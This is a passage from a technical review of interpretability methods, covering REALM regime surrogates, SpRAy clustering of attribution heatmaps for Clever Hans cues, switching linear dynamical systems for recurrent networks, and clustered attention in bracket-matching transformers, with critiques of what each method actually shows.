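This "majority vote" test shows that the experts are useful, but not that the regimes are real. The four equal intervals on the parabola would also pass, since replacing their lines with constants lowers R² from 0.996 to about 0.70.

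The explanatory gate's AUC for recognizing the members of a regime, averaged over the regimes, was 1.000 on Covertype, 0.988 on Bike Sharing and 0.974 on photographs of flowers, but 0.738 on California Housing. Cheng and colleagues attribute the low figure to the large number of regimes there.

High gate recovery makes regimes easier to understand, because a person can see from the input features why an example belongs to one. But it is weak evidence of internal structure. If a linear rule on the inputs reproduces the regimes almost perfectly, they are a simple division of the input space, which a method could in principle find without a network.

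Cheng and colleagues then used the gate for routing and refitted the experts. The largest loss was 1.6 percent, on the flowers, and errors fell slightly on Bike Sharing and California Housing, so a model with two readable linear layers can predict about as well as REALM. On California Housing, the gate reproduced the original regimes poorly, yet predictions were no worse, so the exact boundaries drawn from the student's patterns were not necessary for accuracy.

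These tests lack an important comparison with a surrogate that clusters the raw inputs into the same number of groups and fits the same experts. If its errors were as low, the student's activations would have added nothing to the original surrogate's accuracy. Random groups of similar sizes would be a weaker control.

### The number of regimes and the stability bound

Cheng and colleagues varied the number of regimes, K, from 5 to 200. On California Housing and Covertype, accuracy improved up to 200. They used 150 regimes for California Housing, because going to 200 added little, and 30 for Covertype, to keep the model readable. On Bike Sharing, the best K was 10, with an error of 134.7, but the main comparison used 50 because they matched K to the settings of the competing methods for this dataset and the image datasets. Accuracy fell steadily as K grew on CIFAR-10 but stayed near perfect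 on MNIST.

None of these choices estimates how many regimes the teacher has. We would expect steady improvement from fitting more lines to a smooth curve. The best value on Bike Sharing may reflect a shortage of data, because 11,122 training examples leave an average of only 56 per regime when K is 200. A teacher can label any number of artificial inputs, so experts fitted to its outputs would not face the same shortage, and the best K might well be larger.

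The theoretical analysis explains why more regimes can cost something even when they improve the fit. It assumes that regime k has a vector $v_k$ and that each input goes to the regime with the highest score $v_k\cdot x$. The margin m is the winner's lead over the runner-up. If random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every feature, the probability that the input changes regime is at most

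$$\exp\!\left(-\frac12\left(\frac{m}{2\sigma B}-\sqrt{2\ln(K-1)}\right)_+^2\right),$$

where B is an upper limit on the length of the vectors and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The square root grows with K because every extra regime is another competitor that the noise might favor.

For example, if m/(2σB) is 5 and the margin stays fixed, the bound is 0.4 percent with 5 regimes, 1.5 percent with 10 and 22 percent with 200. In practice, extra boundaries often pass closer to an input and shrink its margin, which would weaken the guarantee further.

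A second part of the analysis concerns when the lasso penalty identifies the features that matter in each regime. If the regimes are equal in size, each has n/K examples, and the smallest coefficient the method can reliably detect grows in proportion to √K. Going from 10 regimes to 50 makes this threshold about 2.2 times larger. The full bound on the probability of selecting the wrong features is the sum of the probability that the lasso fails to identify the right ones, the probability of a switch, and the router's error rate.

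The fitted models depart from this idealized setting in several ways:

- The analysis gives each expert the examples from its true regime, but REALM has to estimate the regimes.
- The analysis requires an exactly linear rule in each regime, while REALM's experts are approximations.
- The true router scores the input features linearly, but REALM compares activation patterns. The gate's AUC of 0.738 on California Housing suggests that the difference can be large.
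- Only a few coefficients should differ from zero. In the largest regime, the fitted experts kept an average of 17.3 of 19 features on Bike Sharing, and all 8 on California Housing and all 54 on Covertype.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the first two simplifications and note that the fitted experts need not be sparse. The analysis shows how stability could depend on K if true regimes exist, but it cannot support the claim that they do.

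The experiments give only indirect evidence that the regimes are stable across runs. REALM's scores varied little over five runs, but two runs can score equally well and still group the inputs differently. A direct check would count how often pairs of inputs that share a regime in one run also share one in the next. The coefficients that Cheng and colleagues interpret come from single runs. In one of these, the same soil type had a coefficient of −7.77 in one regime and +7.76 in another, and it would be useful to know whether that contrast appears in other runs.

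### How much the student's patterns reveal

Each of REALM's regimes is a union of the student's activation regions, but this may constrain the regimes very little. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found that almost every training example had its own activation pattern in most of the trained networks they studied. If every example is alone in its region, any grouping of the examples is a union of regions, and the clustering distance almost entirely determines which examples are grouped together.

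He and colleagues also found nearly unique patterns in untrained networks with one hidden layer of 40 to 60 units on MNIST. One reason is that, with random weights and no constants, the expected share of units whose states differ between two inputs equals the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Clustering the patterns of a wide untrained network therefore amounts to grouping inputs by direction.

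Training does affect how the patterns cluster. He and colleagues clustered patterns with an adapted form of k-means and used the clusters to predict the digits. The predictions were poor for untrained networks but reached about 70 percent accuracy for trained networks with one sufficiently wide hidden layer. They also concluded that the structure of the input data can drive how the patterns are organized. Repeating REALM with an untrained student would help separate the two influences, because any regimes that reappeared would probably reflect the inputs more than the student's training.

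Even if training produced the regimes, they would belong to the student and may differ from the teacher's, because the distillation loss compares only outputs. Suppose the teacher computes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x) for inputs between −1 and 1. A student could match it perfectly with ReLU(2x + 2) − 2. The student's unit is on for every input above −1, so clustering its activation patterns would not separate positive from negative inputs, as clustering the teacher's would.

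Real networks can diverge in this way too. *Knowledge Transfer via Distillation of Activation Boundaries Formed by Hidden Neurons* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) trained students with the same architecture as their teacher to reproduce its hidden activations. With an ordinary squared-error loss, only 56 to 67 percent of the units had the same on/off state in both networks, compared with about 50 percent by chance. A loss designed to match the states raised agreement to between 93 and 96 percent. REALM's distillation constrains the student less than either method, because it does not compare hidden units.

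Studies of language models show that distillation can preserve some mechanisms and lose others. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers. On one task, completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the student was correct 87.3 percent of the time and the teacher 94.0 percent. An attention head in the student's layer 4 closely reproduced the attention pattern of a head in the teacher's layer 9, so this part of the mechanism seems to have survived in a different layer.

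The other task was to identify who receives an object when a sentence mentions two people. Accuracy fell from 94.8 to 35.2 percent, and no head took over the teacher's method of picking the right name. The student could still write fluent text, so its general performance did not reveal the loss.

In that case, the behavior failed and the mechanism changed. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied a number-sequence continuation task on which both the teacher and the student favored the right answer. The student relied more heavily on fewer components and had no counterpart to a teacher head that attends to earlier members of the sequence. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes adding a term to the training objective that aligns chosen components, because a student can match a teacher's outputs without using the same internal algorithm.

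For REALM, it would be enough if inputs that share a regime in the student were also processed alike in the teacher, even if the student does not copy the teacher's parts exactly. Cheng and colleagues call the student's patterns "teacher-aligned", but they do not report comparing them with the teacher's patterns. A simple check would be to test, over many pairs of inputs, whether those with similar patterns in the student also have similar patterns in the teacher. For the tabular data, clustering the teacher's 320 units directly would also be practical.

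Cheng and colleagues report no intervention on the internal units of either network. Testing only the student would not be very informative, because disabling a ReLU unit changes the output only for inputs that turn it on. REALM groups inputs that turn on similar units, so disabling the units typical of one regime would tend to do more damage in that regime almost by construction. This would happen even if the student were approximating a smooth curve with many units, each active over its own range of inputs. A better test would disable parts of the teacher, whose units play no direct role in the clustering, and check whether the damage follows the student's regimes.

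## Clustering image attributions to find prediction strategies

REALM groups inputs by the hidden units they turn on, while Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups images by their attributions, so two images count as similar if the same areas contributed to the classifier's answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced SpRAy to find a classifier's "prediction strategies", especially ones like that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A Clever Hans classifier gives right answers by relying on a cue that merely accompanies them in its data.

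### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy starts with a heatmap for each image in a class, which gives every pixel a score. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute the scores by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the classifier's output and passes it back through the layers, with each unit dividing its share among the units that feed it:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

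Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit j, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit i contributed to unit j, typically an activation times a weight. If a unit with relevance 10 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 7.5 and 2.5. The pixel scores add up to the original output.

SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, such as 20 by 20, and builds a graph that links each heatmap to its nearest neighbors. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of the link between heatmaps i and j, and let D be a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each heatmap's links. The Laplacian of the graph is

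$$L=D-W.$$

The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. In practice, groups of heatmaps usually have a few links between them, so researchers look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump, called an eigengap.

| Links between the heatmaps | Eigenvalues of L |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups of three, all links of weight 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
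| The same groups, plus one link of weight 0.1 between them | 0, 0.06, 3, 3, 3, 3.14 |
| A chain, each heatmap linked only to the next | 0, 0.27, 1, 2, 3, 3.73 |

With two groups, the jump comes after the second eigenvalue, even when a weak link joins them. The chain has no comparable jump.

The last step is to run a clustering method, such as k-means, on the eigenvectors. For the weakly linked groups, the second eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, 0.94, −0.94, −1, −1), which separates them clearly. For the chain, it is proportional to (0.97, 0.71, 0.26, −0.26, −0.71, −0.97), and k-means with K = 2 would still split this smooth sequence in the middle. The eigengap can indicate that this split is unjustified, but the user has to judge how large a jump in the eigenvalues is enough to justify one. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalized version of L, which makes classes with different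 numbers of images comparable.

### Four clusters of horse pictures

They applied SpRAy to two classifiers of everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarizes small visual features across the whole image and in several parts of it, then applies a linear rule to the summaries. The two recognized horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5 percent.

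The network's horse heatmaps formed one cluster, while the Fisher vector classifier's formed four. Heatmaps in one of the four clusters highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other features of riding events. Heatmaps in the remaining two highlighted a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse images carried this tag, and researchers had apparently overlooked it for years.

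One tag cluster contained portrait pictures and the other contained landscape pictures. Shrinking both formats to the same square probably changed the tag's position and shape in the heatmap, which would explain why there were four clusters but only three kinds of cue.

The method also found suspicious cues in other classes. The Fisher vector classifier recognized boats largely by the water around them and used the sky as evidence for airplanes. For the neural network, a small cluster of airplane heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom borders of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

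They also recorded neural networks playing two Atari games for about 95 seconds each. In *Breakout*, the largest cluster covered the early game, when the wall of bricks was mostly intact. A smaller one covered the end, when the network had tunneled through the wall and was keeping the ball above it. In *Video Pinball*, one cluster covered the moves that earned an extra ball. Two others came from the same later phase, in which the network sent the ball up and down through one scoring area. They differed in whether the ball was high or low, so SpRAy again divided one strategy by the position of an object.

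### Changing the suspected cue

Clusters like these suggest a cue, and changing the image can test whether the classifier uses it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labeled it a horse. Erasing the tag left the neural network's output virtually unchanged. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier also recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones.

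They tested the airplane cue more systematically. The network needs square images, so the researchers had extended the shorter side of each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For a plane in flight, this often produces smooth blue strips above and below the picture. They compared this padding with five alternatives:

- **Airplane pictures:** All five alternatives lowered the average airplane score. Random noise lowered it most. Sky-blue strips lowered it less than cropping or strips of a random color did.
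- **Other pictures:** Plain strips of a suitable color raised the airplane score. The effect was larger when the strips were at the top and bottom than when they were at the sides.

This is good evidence that the network treats smooth borders as a sign of an airplane, although most of the relevance in its airplane heatmaps was on the planes themselves.

Such tests are stronger evidence than a clear cluster, but they do not show that a separate mechanism processes the cue. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2s + 3t, where s measures how horse-like the shapes are and t is 1 if there is a tag and 0 otherwise. For pictures with s = 1, the attributions to s and t are (2, 0) without a tag and (2, 3) with one. The pictures form two clusters, and adding a tag always raises the score by 3, but the classifier uses the same formula for every picture.

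The Fisher vector classifier is close to this example, because its final step uses the same linear weights for every image. When the researchers erased the tag, the relevance at its location disappeared while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. We would expect this if the classifier adds up evidence from the tag and from the rest of the picture. If the tag switched the classifier to another method, the horse should matter less in tagged pictures. A direct test would erase the horse from tagged and untagged pictures and compare how far the scores fall.

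For a neural network, we would also need ablations. Pixel heatmaps do not show which parts of the network to disable, but clustering attributions over internal components might.

### Scoring clusters and removing cues

Inspecting eigenvalues by hand is impractical for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) therefore gives each class a separability score, which is high when the class's clusters are far apart relative to the spread within them. The score is averaged over several clusterings, so it depends less on one choice of K.

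They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, they gave a fifth of its training images a distinctive color and trained a network on the result. They then colored every validation image. A network that relied on the color should mistake other digits for the one it had seen in color.

For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the separability score was high and accuracy fell from 98 or 99 percent on uncolored images to below 30 percent. For 8, the score was close to zero, even though the network often mistook colored digits for 8s. For 1, the score was high, but coloring caused comparatively little confusion. SpRAy can therefore miss a cue that the network uses, and can also find clear clusters for a cue that has only a modest effect.

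Anders and colleagues inspected 103 ImageNet classes by eye. Among the 20 classes with the highest scores, a higher score was a good sign that a class contained a suspicious cue. Among 63 random classes and the 20 with the lowest scores, the score was hardly informative. Even within a high-scoring class, the most distinct cluster may be harmless. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters held ordinary pictures of trunks, and a cluster of men's upper bodies ranked third out of 32.

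Anders and colleagues also developed two ways to remove a cue. One of them, augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC), adds the cue to images from other classes and continues training, so that the cue no longer predicts one class. Before this, some digit networks had only about 10 percent accuracy on fully colored images. Afterwards, all of them were nearly as accurate on those images as on the usual test images, where accuracy was about 99 percent.

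Results on ImageNet varied with the cue. Adding a jigsaw pattern to every validation image made accuracy fall sharply in a network given ordinary extra training, but A-ClArC brought it back to about 50 percent. A watermark on pictures of garbage trucks had formed a well-separated cluster with strong heatmap scores. Yet adding it to every validation image barely affected accuracy, with or without A-ClArC. The watermark might still help the network recognize garbage trucks without being strong enough to override evidence for other classes. Erasing it from the garbage-truck pictures would test this.

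The other method, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), changes activations inside the network and needs no retraining. It fits a linear classifier that distinguishes activations for images with and without the cue, and takes the direction v, of length one, that best separates them. It then replaces each activation vector a with

$$a-v\,\bigl(v\cdot(a-z)\bigr),$$

where z is the average for images without the cue. Every image ends up with the same value along v, and nothing else in that layer changes.

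In the class "stole", a kind of shawl, SpRAy had found a cluster of pictures with mannequin heads. Anders and colleagues added the direction corresponding to the mannequin heads to the activations of images from 100 classes. On a normalized scale, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC brought the two scores back to 0.87 and 0.11.

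The recovery is partly guaranteed, because P-ClArC removes the same direction that the researchers had just added. Anders and colleagues recognize this and use heatmaps to check what each direction represents. For another cue, rounded image corners, the heatmaps showed that the correction in a later layer mainly reduced the relevance of the stole itself. Every stole picture with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the examples could not separate the corners from the person or the stole.

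These experiments intervene on the network's internal state, but moving along the mannequin direction changed the scores of images from many classes. That experiment therefore does not isolate a component used only for the mannequin cluster.

### Repeating the method where the cue is known

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied SpRAy to five new datasets instead of repeating the horse and Atari analyses. They knew the misleading cue in each dataset, so they could count how many images SpRAy grouped correctly. For four of the datasets, they made two versions, each with 1,000 images. Some combinations of class and cue had only ten images, as they might in a small medical dataset.

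| Images | Misleading cue | Correct images in each group SpRAy found |
|---|---|---|
| Colored squares, both versions | Background brightness | 81.8–100% |
| Smiling faces, one version | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0–99.4% |
| Tissue samples, one version | Color cast from the hospital | 64.5–99.8% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63.4–96.5% |
| Blond hair, both versions | Gender | No usable groups |

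SpRAy worked almost perfectly on the squares but much worse elsewhere. In the worst case, it put 30 faces in a group that should have contained ten, and only six belonged there. It found no usable groups in the other version of the smiling faces. The networks clearly used this watermark, since their accuracy on the worst-affected group was 7.3 percent in one version and 1.0 percent in the other. Delzer and Bender suggest that the small groups made consistent patterns hard to find. The watermark also appeared in every picture and varied only in opacity, unlike the horse tag, which was either present or absent.

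The results depended heavily on the settings. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew most boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. For the squares, attributions from a middle layer gave clearer groups than those from near the output, but the other datasets usually needed a layer near the output. Heatmaps that looked sensible to people did not reliably give better groups. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have found the same groups.

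SpRAy also picked up unplanned features. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar across the picture and some faces by background color. Both features may have correlated with the class by chance. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks relied on them, so these clusters may or may not reflect real prediction strategies.

Even the success on the squares is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the two groups may be opposite ends of one scale. Background brightness varied continuously, and Delzer and Bender divided it into "dark" and "bright" at the midpoint. Of their plotting methods, UMAP tended to show separate groups and often split the larger group further, while t-SNE often arranged the same images in a smooth sequence by brightness. In one version, the network's output depended almost entirely on which side of a single brightness boundary an image fell.

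The groups were still useful for repairing the network. On that version of the squares, P-ClArC raised average accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue from 51.1 to 76.1 percent when it used SpRAy's groups, and to 78.6 percent when it used the true groups.

### How reliable are the heatmaps?

Different attribution methods can give different heatmaps for the same network. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with gradient maps, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Breakout*, LRP highlighted the ball and, later in training, the tunnel through the bricks. The gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball but not the tunnel. Both methods can be correct, since they measure different things, but clustering their heatmaps could suggest different strategies.

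The contrast between the two photograph classifiers has a related weakness, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for each. The rules for the Fisher vector classifier produced coarser heatmaps, which could explain some of the difference between four clusters and one. The experiments with the tag avoid this problem because they measure the classifier's output directly. Anders and colleagues also cite work showing that people can manipulate a model to produce almost arbitrary heatmaps without changing its predictions.

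*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output. A heatmap that reflects what the network learned should change. Gradient maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation changed very little. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that heatmaps from several other methods, including versions of LRP, hardly depended on the later layers. If that applies to the heatmaps SpRAy uses, its clusters may mostly reflect the visual features that early layers detect rather than how the network turns them into a decision.

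Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), a team that includes several of SpRAy's creators, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They argue that strongly active units in the lower layers are likely to keep contributing strongly after the layers above them are randomized, so heatmaps should change only partly. They also show that uninformative, noisy heatmaps can easily score well on the test. These points are a good reason not to rank attribution methods by the test alone, but they do not establish that clusters of LRP heatmaps reflect different decision processes. Repeating SpRAy after randomizing the later layers would help check this, because any clusters that remained could not be evidence of what those layers had learned.

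## Discrete states fitted to the hidden activity of sequence models

SpRAy assigns each image to one group, but a network that reads a sequence may change what it does partway through. At each step of a sequence, a recurrent neural network (RNN) computes its hidden state, a list of numbers, from the previous hidden state and the new input. Researchers often describe this hidden activity, and similar recordings from animal brains, as switching among a few discrete states.

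### Linear rules that take turns

A switching linear dynamical system is a mixture surrogate for activity that unfolds over time. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, write it as

$$x_{t+1}=A_k\,x_t+b_k+\text{noise},\qquad\text{where } k=z_{t+1}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the activity at step t, and $z_t$ is the discrete state at that step, numbered from 1 to K. Each state has its own matrix A and vector b, so it works like a linear expert, and the process that chooses z works like a router.

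In the standard version, the next discrete state depends only on the current one. If a state has a 90 percent chance of continuing at each step, it lasts ten steps on average, wherever the activity happens to be. The recurrent version lets the position of the activity influence the switch. With two states, the probability that the next one is state 1 is

$$P(z_{t+1}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R\cdot x_t+r)}},$$

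where the weights R and the constant r may depend on the current state. The two states are equally likely where $R\cdot x_t+r=0$, which is a flat boundary. Each further state adds another flat boundary.

Linderman and colleagues tested the recurrent version on an artificial system in which four linear rules moved a point around an oval track. From 10,000 steps of noisy observations, it recovered the four rules and the times of the switches, with some uncertainty near the switches. They also fitted it to the Lorenz attractor, a smooth chaotic system whose path loops around two lobes. Two discrete states approximated it well although its equations contain no switch, so a good fit doesn't show whether a system actually switches between rules.

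### Smooth dynamics cut into pieces

Mudrik, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) for learning the latent components*, show that the discrete states can be arbitrary. In one test, a point moved along a spiral and sped up at regular intervals. The recurrent switching model used three discrete states for one rule running at different speeds, and it merged the two fastest speeds. In another test, a point circled a sphere, and the angle of its path occasionally changed at random. The angle could take any value, but the switching model learned only four angles because it had only four states.

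Both systems did change abruptly, so the switches partly reflected real changes. The mistake was to treat each value of a continuous parameter as a separate rule. The method that Mudrik and colleagues propose can rescale and blend its linear rules, and it needed one rule for the spiral and two for the sphere.

Gradual transitions cause a different artifact. In *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024) simulated a system that rotates clockwise on one side of a line and counterclockwise on the other, with a smooth blend in between. They gave the recurrent switching model the correct number of states, two, but it still put the boundary in the wrong place. Near the boundary, it flipped back and forth between its two rules, producing oscillations that the true system did not have.

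Their own model, which assumes linear rules that blend smoothly, recovered the boundary. Some of its advantage may come from working in continuous time rather than from smoothness, because the simulated data ran in continuous time and the switching model had to use 20-millisecond steps. Another continuous-time method, which has no regimes, also reconstructed the dynamics better than the switching model.

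Nair and colleagues fitted a four-state switching model to the activity of neurons in a mouse's hypothalamus and found an approximate line attractor, a line of activity patterns along which activity barely drifts. They linked it to aggression. Hu and colleagues refitted recordings of 104 of these neurons with their smooth model and found slow activity in the same place, so the line attractor does not seem to depend on hard switches between states.

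### Fixed points as an independent description

For an artificial network, researchers can check fitted states against its own equations. If F is the function that updates the hidden state h for an input u, a fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged:

$$h^*=F(h^*,u^*).$$

Researchers search for these points by starting from hidden states that the network visits and adjusting them to minimize $\|h-F(h,u^*)\|^2$. The search also finds slow points, where the state changes very little.

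Near a fixed point, the network usually behaves much like a linear system. The Jacobian, a matrix of slopes, describes how a small disturbance changes in one step. The disturbance shrinks along directions whose eigenvalue has magnitude less than 1, grows where the magnitude is greater than 1, and persists where it equals 1. A fixed point that is stable in some directions and unstable in others is called a saddle.

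A network with one unit that computes $h_t=\tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.958. Small disturbances grow at 0, where the slope is 2, and die out at the other two points, where the slope is 0.17. A hidden state of 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64 and settles near 0.958, while −0.1 settles near −0.958, so the network can store one bit.

The recurrent network's two regimes are real, since pushing the hidden state from 0.958 to −0.1 makes it settle at the other stable point. But both regimes use the same unit, so ablating it would destroy both. A regime in a recurrent network can therefore be a real state of the dynamics without having its own components.

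Fixed points offer an independent check because researchers can find them without first choosing a number of regimes. The search still depends on where it starts and on how slow a point must be to count as fixed. It also does not determine which fixed point best describes the network at a given hidden state, so researchers usually pick the nearest.

### A surrogate trained alongside its network

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, build fixed points into the surrogate. Its state $a_t$ follows

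$$a_t-e_t=J_h(e_t)\,(a_{t-1}-e_t)+J_u(e_t)\,(u_t-u^*).$$

The matrices $J_h$ and $J_u$ contain the RNN's derivatives with respect to its hidden state and its input, evaluated at an expansion point $e_t$. A small second network computes $e_t$ from $a_{t-1}$. The surrogate therefore doesn't learn separate matrices for each regime, and its expansion points can form a few clusters or a continuous line.

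Smith and colleagues train the RNN, the surrogate and the small network together. The loss adds four terms: the RNN's error on the task, the surrogate's error on the task, and the two penalties

$$R_e=\sum_t\|e_t-F(e_t,u^*)\|^2,\qquad R_a=\sum_t\|a_t-h_t\|^2.$$

The first penalty pushes expansion points toward fixed points, and the second keeps the surrogate's state close to the RNN's. In the memory task below, these penalties had weights of 100 and 10, compared with 3 and 1 for the task errors.

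In the three-bit memory task, the network receives signals of −1, 0 or +1 on three channels and has to output the last nonzero signal on each. These last signals have eight possible combinations, and the expansion points formed eight tight clusters. A numerical search of the trained RNN found its slowest points in the same eight places.

The network received two noisy streams and a context signal that specified which one to sum. The expansion points formed two lines, one for each context, and movement along a line tracked the running total. The two contexts are therefore sensible regimes, but dividing either line into smaller regimes would be arbitrary.

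**Monkey reaching.** The RNN was part of a model that reproduces the activity of 202 neurons recorded during arm movements. Although the surrogate could use many regimes, it used the same linear system at every step of every trial, across 108 kinds of reach. A separate method for finding rotations in the activity gave similar frequencies.

The loss rewards agreement between expansion points and fixed points, so the agreement is partly a result of training, and the numerical search mainly confirms that the training worked. Smith and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training RNNs on the same tasks without the surrogate. For the two-stream task, the RNN trained this way had basically the same pair of lines, and for the monkey data the solution did not change dramatically.

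On the memory task, however, joint training with the surrogate changed how the RNN held its memories. The ordinary RNN had stable fixed points at the eight memories and saddles between them, so small disturbances to a memory died out. In the jointly trained RNN, the eight points were only marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1, so some disturbances would persist. The same change occurred when joint training began from an RNN that had already learned the task.

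Joint training is a reasonable way to make a network that people can analyze, but with an existing network it could change the mechanism the surrogate is supposed to describe. Freezing the RNN and training only the small network that chooses expansion points would avoid this, although the approximation might be worse.

### Discrete states in written reasoning

Similar models now describe how language models reason in writing. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson (2025) sampled hidden states once per sentence and fitted a single linear rule to the changes between them. The errors clustered around several sizes, which motivated a model that switches between regimes. But a single smooth nonlinear rule could also produce errors like these if a linear rule fits it well in some places and badly in others.

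In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four base models with versions trained further for reasoning. They compressed the activations for each sentence and chose the number of states using a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. In all four pairs, transitions between states were further from random switching in the reasoning model than in the base model. The effective number of states rose from 2.6 to 5.3 in the smallest pair but only from 4.60 to 4.65 in the Llama pair.

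They ran several controls, which support different claims:

- **Shuffled labels:** Applying each state's rule at the wrong times made predictions worse. The four lines fitted to the parabola would fail in the same way, so this does not show that the states are discrete.
- **Shuffled sentences:** When the sentences were out of order, the switching model predicted worse than a single linear rule. The structure therefore depends on the order of the reasoning, but smoothly changing activity would too.
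- **No preference for lasting states:** Removing the prior that favors staying in the same state changed almost nothing, so that assumption did not create the result.

They also nudged a base model's activations toward the dynamics of its reasoning counterpart, and the base model then did better on hard problems it had consistently failed. This is good evidence that the fitted dynamics capture something the models use. It would support the discrete states in particular only if these nudges worked better than nudges from a surrogate that doesn't switch between states.

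### Clusters inside a bracket-matching transformer

The switching models describe activity from outside the network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) instead put the discrete groups into the network and ran it. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched.

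Each transformer had two layers, with one attention head per layer. An attention head computes a query for the current position and a key for each position it can attend to, and it takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second appeared to use depth to find the matching bracket.

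The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and ran k-means on each set separately. They then replaced every key and query in the second layer with its nearest cluster center, left the rest of the network unchanged, and compared the modified network's predictions with the original's. With 16 clusters of each kind, most query clusters corresponded to one depth, and the nearest key cluster usually had the same depth. This suggests a simple set of rules, such as "at depth four, look for a bracket at depth four".

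They tried two other simplifications. One used singular value decomposition to keep only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most. The other, one-hot attention, gave all the attention to the best-matching position.

| | Seen structures | Unseen structures | Unseen depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original | Perfect | Nearly perfect | About 75% |
| Agreement with k-means centers | Fairly close | Lower | Lower |
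| Agreement with a few directions | Nearly 100% with four directions | Considerably lower | Lower |
| Agreement with one-hot attention | Close | Close | Lower |

A structure here is a sequence of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type. On new structures, the original still worked almost perfectly, while the simplified versions made mistakes. The greater length of many new strings does not fully explain this gap, because it also appeared among strings of at most 32 brackets. Someone who tested the k-means version only on familiar structures would have missed the gap and could reasonably have concluded that the clusters explain the attention head.

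Clustering lost information that the network needed for harder strings. On new structures, the simplified models tended to attend too far back, by an even number of positions. Keys and queries separate odd depths from even ones very clearly, but separate depths such as four and six less clearly. Clustering preserved the larger difference but blurred the smaller one.

Clustering also has trouble with depths not seen in training. No training string reached depth 13, so a bracket at that depth has to be assigned the center of a shallower group. The original network places deeper brackets roughly where the pattern for shallower ones predicts, although it separates them less well. Depth in this network is therefore closer to a scale that extends beyond the training data than to a fixed list of cases.

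Including deeper strings when fitting the clusters might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can be important for new inputs while accounting for little of the variation in activity. Methods that preserve the largest differences could miss it even with better data.

One-hot attention had the opposite effect, making the simplified model slightly more accurate than the original at new depths. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much over the others, and one-hot attention removed that error. Users therefore can't assume that a surrogate will understate what a network can do.

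Attention patterns are also uncertain evidence of mechanism. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a transformer trained on bracket sequences that had over 96 percent accuracy, but whose readable attention patterns were all misleading. The evidence is stronger for the clusters that Friedman and colleagues studied, since changing the keys and queries changed the network's predictions.

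### The same gap in computer code

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers, with four attention heads per layer, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time by keeping only some of the directions in its keys and queries. They counted how often the prediction stayed the same in cases where the original model had been right.

Agreement was higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go code, and it did not fall noticeably on more deeply nested Java functions. A suggested explanation is that surrounding code often reveals the type of bracket, so the network has less need to track depth exactly.

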